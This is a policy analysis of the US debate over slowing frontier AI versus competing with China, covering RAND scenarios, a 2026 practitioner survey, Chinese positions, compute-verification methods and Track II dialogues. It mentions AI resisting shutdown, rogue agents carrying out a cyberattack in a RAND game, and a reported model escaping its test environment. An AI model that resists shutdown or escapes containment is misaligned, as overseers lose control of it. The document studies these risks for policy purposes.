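Officials who disagree about pacing AI usually accept that China could pull ahead and that AI could do great harm. Condoleezza Rice said the United States had to win the race but also urged caution, and Mark Beall wants to beat China but dreads superintelligence. The disagreement is over which danger should decide policy when a measure reduces one and increases the other.

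### The two camps

One camp considers Chinese dominance a greater danger than loss of control. Its members include Hegseth, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, Condoleezza Rice, Matt Pottinger and the commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Their ranking matches American strategy under both parties. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, one speaker traced that strategy to Trump's first term, when officials concluded that only China had the means to displace the United States as the world's most influential country. Biden's 2022 defense strategy called China the "pacing challenge," the rival against which the Pentagon measures itself. Officials who joined the government after 2017 have worked under this ranking throughout their government careers.

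The other camp worries most about an AI catastrophe. Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms control official, belongs to it, as did the Harris brothers when they wrote Gladstone's 2024 plan. Mullen and Susan Rice probably do too, since they asked for a ban on superintelligence. Outside government, the Future of Life Institute is the camp's main organizer. The camp's closest thing to an official sponsor was the State Department bureau that paid for the Gladstone plan, but the department distanced itself from the result.

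Many people fit neither camp. Jake Sullivan wants the largest possible lead in chips but doesn't want to stay ahead at the expense of safety. Fudan University's Chinese summary (2026) of the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* describes a similar split worldwide between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. In the paper itself, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that each side needs part of what the other wants. In their view, people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and they can arrange this only if rival powers are stable enough to let them.

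The camps already agree on several measures, often for different reasons.

| Measure | The camp that ranks China first | The camp that ranks catastrophe first |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | For: they keep China behind | For: they give American labs time for safety work |
| Security of model weights | For: China can't take American models for free | For: nobody can recall a stolen model or keep its safeguards in place |
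| Testing | Mostly for: troops need systems that work | For: testers may find dangerous behavior before release |
| Pacing | Against: it gives up part of the lead | For: it gives researchers time to learn how to control AI |
| Agreements with Beijing | Mostly against: China might cheat | For: American restraint can't prevent an accident in China |

The agreement is weakest on testing, which Hegseth listed among the things to unblock. It is stronger on chip controls, though for different reasons. Pottinger wants to use them to slow China's military, while the Gladstone plan would have tightened them to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

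A simple comparison shows why the camps split over pacing. Suppose pacing lowers the chance of losing control by *a* and raises the chance that China takes the lead by *b*. It is worthwhile if

a × C > b × D

where C is the harm from losing control and D is the harm from a Chinese lead. If *a* is 2 percentage points and *b* is 10, an official should support pacing only if losing control would be more than five times as bad. Someone who imagines human extinction will easily accept that, while someone who imagines a costly cyberattack probably won't.

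Officials who agree about how harmful loss of control and losing to China would be can still disagree about how much slowing American labs would change the risk of each. If Chinese labs would soon take the same risks, slowing American labs might barely reduce the risk of losing control. If Parrack is right that a chip shortage holds Chinese research to about half speed, slowing American labs would add little to the risk of losing to China. An official can therefore think that loss of control is likely and still oppose pacing, so it is hard to infer officials' positions on pacing from how much they worry about loss of control.

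### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global risks, has put both dangers into one list. He spent more than a decade at the Pentagon and was executive director of its 2018 defense strategy, one of the documents that put competition with China at the center of American planning. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that AGI was plausible enough for the government to plan for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd:

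1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in cyberspace.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what wins wars, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide. The country that adopted it best might then gain more than the country that invented it.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon.
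4. **Artificial entities.** AGI might act on its own in ways its makers never intended, and in the extreme case resist being turned off.
5. **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself start a war, because governments act on what they believe a rival can do.

On this list, losing to China could result from a wonder weapon or a systemic shift, and loss of control is the extreme case of the artificial entity problem. The list doesn't rank the problems or give their probabilities. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

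For example, a crash program to build a wonder weapon could cause the instability described in the fifth problem. If the armed forces spread AI widely to benefit from a systemic shift, more people could steal or misuse it. Confining the best models to a few secret labs would keep them from terrorists but make foreign governments more suspicious.

Mitre suggested that senators use the list to judge the Pentagon's next defense strategy. A strategy that dealt only with China would leave out at least two of the five problems. In a video of his testimony, Mitre also asked the government to learn what the technology can do, look for military uses and prepare for contingencies, including a loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead. Both camps could accept these proposals, because none of them requires American labs to slow down or speed up.

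Others have also tried to address loss of control and competition with China together. Panelists convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that American AI strategy could not ignore China, but they warned against treating the competition as a simple race between two similar rivals. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats loss of control as a problem of indications and warning, the branch of intelligence work that looks for early signs of an attack. Officials who have spent their careers watching for Chinese or Russian attacks are already familiar with this approach.

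### What players chose in two crisis games

RAND has also tested how people choose between the dangers under pressure, using exercises in which players act as the president's senior security advisers in a near-future crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game in which intelligence agencies learn that China has started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

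The players divided much as the two camps do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's AI or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

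*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a second game, which RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025. The game begins with a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and power and water systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

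Until the players knew who the attacker was, they wanted incompatible things. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down computer networks. Once they knew it was an AI, all four groups thought cooperation with China was vital and wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand.

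This is good evidence that people who fear China will still cooperate with it when they are certain that AI is out of control. In a real crisis, officials might not have that certainty. An official who sees China as the greater threat would probably suspect China until someone proved otherwise, and by then American forces might already be moving.

Despite the rogue AI, some players in every run wanted plans for developing AI faster, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. They also worried that China or another country would take advantage of the chaos.

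Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and most of the rest were analysts at RAND and other research organizations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. Smith and colleagues disclose gifts from donors who have long worried about AI catastrophes, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, though they say donors have no influence over the findings.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

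The best evidence of private opinion is a September 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, with a foreword by Shanahan. They knew of no earlier public data on how the national security community sees AI. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They recruited people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each person $150.

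Most respondents (87%) serve or have served in the government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of those had worked at the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. Only 21%, or about 20 people, had worked in the intelligence community. The answers were confidential, so serving officials could disagree with the administration without risking their jobs. But the published results don't separate serving officials from former ones.

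**Speed and safety.** When asked to choose between speed and safety in developing AI, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. The three-point difference between safety and speed is three or four people. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points, so the survey doesn't show that safety is more popular. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where 12% strongly favored safety and only 2% strongly favored speed.

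The same answers can support opposite headlines, because 70% chose safety or balance and 67% chose speed or balance. "Balance" could also describe acceleration with safeguards.

Respondents' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and many clustered near the two ends, so few respondents gave an answer close to the median. They may also have had different events in mind, from an agent that escapes control for a few hours to one that nobody can shut down.

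They also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. Their median forecast for AGI was 2032. None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope.

Of the respondents, 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most thought this less likely, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents therefore think people could lose control of some AI without mass deaths.

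The survey question closest to whether the race is worth the danger was how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit. Some respondents might have accepted more risk if told that China would otherwise take the lead and run the same risk.

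Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared these limits with each person's estimate of the risk. Their finding that 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable became one of the survey's best-known results. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than they would accept. Another nine (16%) put it in the same range as their limit, and may not think it is too high. Together, these 34 people make up 31% of the whole sample. The result shows that many practitioners think the country is taking too large a risk, but not that most do.

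Only 10% of these practitioners would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. General-purpose systems with little autonomy got 28%, as did highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose. The leading AI companies are prioritizing the combination that few practitioners chose, building general-purpose agents that work for hours on their own. But practitioners with other priorities don't necessarily want anyone to stop building such agents.

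When respondents picked their top three threats from AI, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons made with AI's help, and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. But when asked about putting AI into the armed forces, their top concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what commanders can control. This ranked above the fear that an adversary's AI would erode American superiority.

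Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, while 7% thought it would make escalation less likely. Most (61%) said the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% disagreed. Yet respondents had the least confidence in international coordination as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe, at 44%. They had the most confidence in testing, which roughly three-quarters thought effective.

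These answers are compatible, since an official may think an agreement is worth trying but expect it to do less than a good test. The questions also covered different things. A treaty on drones would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model, so support for arms control is weak evidence of support for agreements to pace frontier AI.

The two camps are clearest in the free-text answers, where some respondents wanted to win the competition and others would have moved resources into arms control even if that meant losing some capability. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk." But the most common complaint was that the government was too slow to understand and adopt AI. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Many respondents who worried about autonomous AI also wanted the Pentagon to buy software faster.

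Many also wrote that the government can't evaluate AI independently and has to rely on the companies that sell it, a finding that Cybersecurity Dive singled out in its coverage. Officials who can't check the labs' claims will struggle to estimate either the risk of losing control or the size of the lead over China.

### How far to trust the survey

The sample probably overstates concern about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Security officials who rarely think about AI had little chance of being included. Specialists may worry more because they know more, but they may also have chosen the field because they were already worried.

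A modest difference between people who answered and people who didn't could reverse the result on speed and safety. Those who answered leaned toward safety by 3 points. If the other 239 people invited had leaned toward speed by 10 points, the whole group would have leaned toward speed by about 6.

The Future of Life Institute funded the project and was also a partner in it. A funder can influence which subjects a survey covers and who agrees to take it, even without determining the conclusions. This survey was designed partly to find out how practitioners see loss of control. If a defense contractor had paid for it, I would expect fewer questions about catastrophe and more about Chinese capabilities.

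Some public claims about the survey went beyond its results. Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). But the median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this would probably not happen.

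The survey's timing probably had the opposite effect. It closed on July 15, days before the summer's best-known incident became public. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the July break-ins and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the press release for the survey, Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. They might well have made respondents more worried, though a rogue AI can also make people want better AI for defense, as it did for the players in RAND's second game.

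None of the published results concerns a pause, pacing, a compute limit or a ban on superintelligence. Respondents also didn't have to choose directly between a higher risk of losing control and a higher risk of losing to China. They estimated the danger, but not how much a slower pace would reduce it.

### Where opinion is more cautious than policy

Even with these limits, the answers are more cautious than the policies the same community was carrying out. The table compares the answers with 2026 policy.

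| Subject | Respondents | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against safety | 29% leaned toward speed | Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" |
| Testing | The highest-rated protection against catastrophe | Hegseth listed it among the things to unblock; the June memorandum requires "rigorous" testing |
| Lethal weapons that act without human authorization | 56% would ban them | No ban; the June memorandum told the Pentagon to rewrite its rules on autonomy |
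| Mass surveillance using AI | 52% would ban it | The June memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance |
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96% want humans to make them | Humans make them |

The respondents' views are furthest from Hegseth's January strategy and closer to the June memorandum, and they barely differ from policy on nuclear weapons. These differences would probably be smaller in a sample with fewer AI specialists, but that sample would have to be very different for most of its members to strongly favor speed.

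The evidence therefore counts against the claim that most of the security establishment privately wants to go as fast as possible. It doesn't show that most would slow frontier AI, and the written answers suggest that many would rather the government caught up with it. Officials' answers on pacing would probably depend on what China did, so a better survey would ask the question twice, once assuming Chinese labs also slowed down and once assuming they didn't.

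## Whether China would slow down too, and whether it could be checked

American opponents of a slowdown usually assume that China would keep going. Supporters of an agreement think China might slow down too, if each side could check that the other was complying. The September calls for pacing tested neither belief, because Trump had rejected them before Beijing replied, leaving China with no American offer to accept or refuse.

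### China's reply to the calls for pacing

On September 14, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about calls by Elon Musk and others to slow down. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

Guo was probably objecting to talk of China as a threat, although in English Guo seems to dismiss fears about AI. The Chinese wording, in Sputnik's *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), is closer to "spreading threat narratives," and the reporter had also mentioned the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American security. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) likewise linked the reply to Amodei's request that Washington curb Chinese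 AI. Guo didn't address whether frontier AI was dangerous or whether China would slow down.

State media were more hostile. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Many Americans suspect China of the same thing. Ma's suspicion had some basis, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would slow Chinese labs first and American labs later, if at all.

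Not every Chinese writer saw a trick. In August, a Chinese military news site republished a blogger's post, *美国AI发展开始退缩了吗 减速共识加速形成*, which said American companies wanted to slow down but were afraid to do it alone. The blogger took the summer's incidents seriously. However, one post is weak evidence of what Chinese officers think.

### What worries Chinese officials

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who oversees China's intelligence service and secret police, published an article on the dangers of AI the day before Guo spoke. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six risks, beginning with the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security." Chen feared that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumors cheaply and in large quantities. He also named Anthropic's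 Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking was becoming easier, though he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China.

These fears give the Communist Party good reason to control AI but little reason to slow frontier research. Existing models can already write propaganda, and censors can respond by regulating what companies offer the public. China could even build its own hacking models faster because it fears American ones.

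The next day, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a document that comes closer to Amodei's concerns. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement and said people should watch whether its speed and direction would escape human control. TC260 has issued a version of this framework every year since 2024, so its concern is not just a response to the September debate. But the framework is guidance, not law, and it puts innovation and development first.

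China has some binding rules. Companies must put AI services for the public through a government security review and register them before launch, whereas the American review of frontier models is officially voluntary. The Chinese requirement doesn't limit what a lab may train. Baker, Kulp and colleagues noted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that Beijing had retreated from stricter safety proposals while people in China argued that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

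The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that a leading Chinese model had escaped a test environment, as some American models had. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's opposition to pacing may soften as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### Three readings of China's aims

Americans who believe that China is racing for superintelligence can point to Chen Yixin's article, translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Chen called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wanted China to mobilize resources nationwide. He had made a similar argument about military AI in April, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). These statements are good evidence that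 a senior official sees a contest over AI, but weaker evidence of a race for superintelligence, because Chen also called for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach."

That phrase fits a second reading, in which China mainly wants to use AI widely and stop depending on foreign technology. Its "AI Plus" program aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The Carnegie Endowment found that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes academics and engineers who think this push has been badly coordinated. Their complaints suggest Beijing has put real effort into adoption.

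A third reading is that China would bargain if the United States treated it as an equal. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher whom Qi quoted, said no country could handle AI's challenges alone and called for major economies to coordinate. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, relayed the view that even the winner of a race could not escape AI's risks. TC260's warning about self-improvement also suggests that the two countries share a danger they could discuss. But China gives up nothing by making these statements, and none of them is an offer to slow down.

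The second reading has the most evidence, but it doesn't settle whether China would accept limits. A government that wants AI in factories and hospitals would lose little by giving up superintelligence, but it would probably refuse a limit that also kept its ordinary models behind America's. The third reading is the hardest to judge without making China an offer, and China would probably ask for relief from chip controls in return. Amodei and many officials want to tighten those controls, so they may have to choose between a larger lead and a better chance of an agreement.

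### What inspectors would check

Any of these readings could be wrong, so the United States and China would each want to check that the other was keeping an agreement. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a country should hold back if it is at least 33% sure that its rival will, though a country that dreads coming second needs to be 95% sure.

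According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that known data centers are doing only what their owners declare and that nobody has large hidden ones. Inspectors would count chips, measure power and examine large training runs. The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues' work and on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
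|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips sold or smuggled earlier | Feasible, because few companies make advanced chips |
| Satellite images | Data centers above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Available now |
| Power-grid data | Unusually large users of electricity | Small sites, which look like ordinary businesses | Needs help from utilities |
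| Power meters at declared sites | Large amounts of extra work | Hidden work that uses little energy | Available now, but weak alone |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Undeclared sites | Needs development |
| Security features in the chips | What each chip has run | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Needs development |
| Inspectors and embedded evaluators | Logs, code and contradictions between employees | Places they may not enter | Usable soon if both governments agree |
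| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects of any size | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Available now |

The most informative verification tools are the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cloud records, power monitoring and physical inspection as usable now. Chips that meter their own work, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and remote off-switches all need more research. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues thought governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware and building a data center that both sides trusted.

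Evaluators embedded in a lab would have access to its models, logs, processes and internal messages, so they could notice a new training method that satellites would miss. But each government would probably regard the other's evaluators as spies, since they could learn how the best models work. To reduce this problem, Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that analyze confidential data and show inspectors only whether the lab has complied.

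### Hiding work inside a declared data center

Checking computation with a power meter is harder than it looks, because the energy each calculation uses varies with the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and the numbers themselves, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much an operator could hide this way. A cheating operator does its declared work as efficiently as possible, then uses the energy it saved for secret work. The meter shows a total that an honest but less efficient operator might have used.

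If we ignore the energy that cooling and idle equipment use, and the machine has enough free time, the hidden work can reach this share of its capacity:

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use of a hidden one.

Suppose the declared work takes half the capacity and uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.8. The operator can hide 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) / 0.8, or about 31% of capacity. If inspectors rerun some of the declared work and narrow the range to between 1 and 1.05, the figure drops to about 3%.

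On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the measured ranges were so wide that a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. That is the worst case, but a schedule designed to cheat could still hide at least 41%. Rerunning the declared work, along with other restrictions, cut the upper limit to 5.9%.

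At a large site, even 5.9% is a lot of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.16 million H100s, so its owner might hide the equivalent of 68,000. The same share of China's Horinger site would be about 4,800. If the limit were similar for newer chips, China would have more to fear from hidden work in American data centers than the United States would from hidden work in Chinese ones.

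### Finding hidden data centers

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

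A country that tried to disguise its site could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more work to trace many of the rest but leave roughly a million unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding a data center underwater would be harder than the alternatives, partly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

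A hidden site matters more when the limit is low. At the speed used earlier, 10,000 H100s would pass Gladstone's example ceiling of 10^25 operations in 29 days. The same chips would take about 24 years to reach 3 × 10^27, the rough estimate for the largest models of late 2026, and 100,000 H100s would take more than two years. A million could do it in three months, but they would draw about a gigawatt, which would be very hard to hide. Satellites are therefore much better at detecting violations of a limit near today's frontier than of one as low as Gladstone's.

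### New START and Iraq

The Soviet Union long refused to let foreign inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says this delayed early arms control, and that the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. By the time New START took effect in 2011, Russia and the United States were willing to accept much closer checks. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, with an identifying number for each, and could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. They made 328 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and in those years the United States repeatedly found Russia in compliance. But the checks depended on both governments' cooperation, and Russia later refused to let the inspections resume and suspended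 its participation in 2023.

Nuclear inspections in the 1980s failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and reported no violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large program to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it at the same complex the agency had been visiting. The inspectors had mostly checked what Iraq chose to show them, and in 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules that gave inspectors access to more places.

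An AI agreement could copy New START's lists and surprise visits, since inspectors can number and count chips too. But unlike a warhead, which has one purpose, the same chip can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites, and a legal right to it may not be enough. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

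Military data centers would be an especially hard case. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to include them. American agencies would have to consider whether to let Chinese inspectors into their own classified sites, and many officials would find such inspections harder to accept than a limit on companies.

### Research that needs few chips

Skeptics argue that counting chips misses the most important work, because researchers can look for better training methods on very little hardware. Barnett's earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), found that about half the innovations it examined from two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. It also found that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. No known method can find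 every cluster of eight chips in the world.

Scher replies that a lab with a new idea still needs a lot of compute to find out whether it is useful, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Barnett adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. A secret project would also need people who can advance the frontier. There are a few thousand or tens of thousands of them, and a rival might notice if some disappeared from public research.

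This reply is good for now, but it will weaken. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that needs 3 × 10^27 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^26 in three years, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train it in under eleven months. At the high end, the same site could train it in about five months after one year of progress. AI that can do research would also let a secret project manage with fewer people. Once such a model exists, a few chips can run a copy, and no inspector can prove that its owner has deleted every copy.

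Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties. Barnett concludes that holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as compute. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such limits, including interviews, code reviews and rewards for whistleblowers. He guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. A ban might stop most companies and academics, but it would not deter a government running a secret project, because that government controls the police.

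## Unofficial US-China dialogues among former officials and experts

Between May 2024 and September 2026, the American and Chinese governments held no dedicated talks on AI, but former officials, scholars and scientists from the two countries kept meeting to look for limits that both governments might accept. The results of those meetings are some of the best evidence of whether talking to China achieves anything.

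### How a Track II dialogue works

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between people outside government Track 2. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials who attend in a private capacity. Usually, a think tank or university on each side picks a team and foundations pay for the talks. The teams often meet in a third country.

Participants speak off the record so that they can try out ideas their governments haven't approved. Some groups publish nothing for years, while others publish what they agreed on. In October 2025 the China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held the eighth round of a private dialogue on the digital economy, including chips and AI. The National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) names the delegates and gives their joint recommendations.

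The results of these dialogues reach governments mostly through personal contacts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the American team met Pentagon officials before a May 2024 round and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant said that former officials "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in unofficial US-China talks, said that people in government have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. Outsiders can do that work, and officials can disown their suggestions.

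### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The best documented of these dialogues is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It grew out of a session on AI at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua center, and the teams first met that October. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, have funded the dialogue.

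By January 2025, Colin Kahl, Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy until 2023, was leading the American team. The transcript of a public event that month, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is the fullest account of how the talks work. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts.

The agenda is mainly military. The teams have discussed how weapons identify targets, whether they comply with international law and how to keep people in charge of them. These are limits on use, the mildest form of restraint, so a former official who joins the talks doesn't necessarily favor slowing frontier AI.

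Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the most useful early step was an exchange of memos on how AI can fail. A side that believes the other doesn't understand the dangers will expect it to rush, and will be tempted to cut corners itself. Each team learned from the memos that the other understood them. It is harder to know whether the two armed forces drew the same conclusion.

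The teams also played through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with simple hypotheticals, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team in a crisis that an AI error had made worse. She made it unclear which country had caused the accident so that the players would think about a danger they shared. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their different choices showed what each feared most.

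The dialogue's main publications are glossaries, which the teams wrote separately to show where their meanings differed. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system." The loss doesn't have to be lasting, so the definition might cover an agent that its operators soon shut down. The glossary's threshold for existential risk is permanent harm to at least a fifth of the world's population, about 1.6 billion people, or the immediate loss of half the world's infrastructure. An American expert who uses the term this way does not necessarily expect extinction.

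Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, found the Chinese participants more skeptical than the Americans about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong Ting of Tsinghua partly agreed and said that many Chinese researchers and companies focus on practical systems. This difference matters for any attempt to slow frontier AI, because people who doubt that AGI is coming have little reason to bargain over it. These views date from January 2025, though, before the incidents of 2026.

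### Scientists, weapons testers and Henry Kissinger

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists and come closer to the question of pacing. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, convenes them, and participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Unlike most Track II groups, they publish a joint statement after each meeting. The first four meetings had these results:

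- **Ditchley Park, England, October 2023:** a call for governments and developers to coordinate on AI safety.
- **Beijing, March 2024:** a set of red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval.
- **Venice, September 2024:** proposals for emergency agreements between countries and for research on verification.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** a call for developers to show that their systems are safe and for red lines that outsiders can check.

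The Beijing red line, a limit on self-improving AI, covers part of what lab employees warned about in July 2026. Leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed to it more than two years before that warning, but neither the US nor the Chinese government adopted it.

INHR, a Geneva-based nonprofit led by the former American diplomat Eric Richardson, runs talks on military AI. The Thailand round was probably one of these, though the participants who described it to DefenseScoop didn't name the organizer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, joined the talks around 2020. The group worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then on standards for testing and for investigating accidents.

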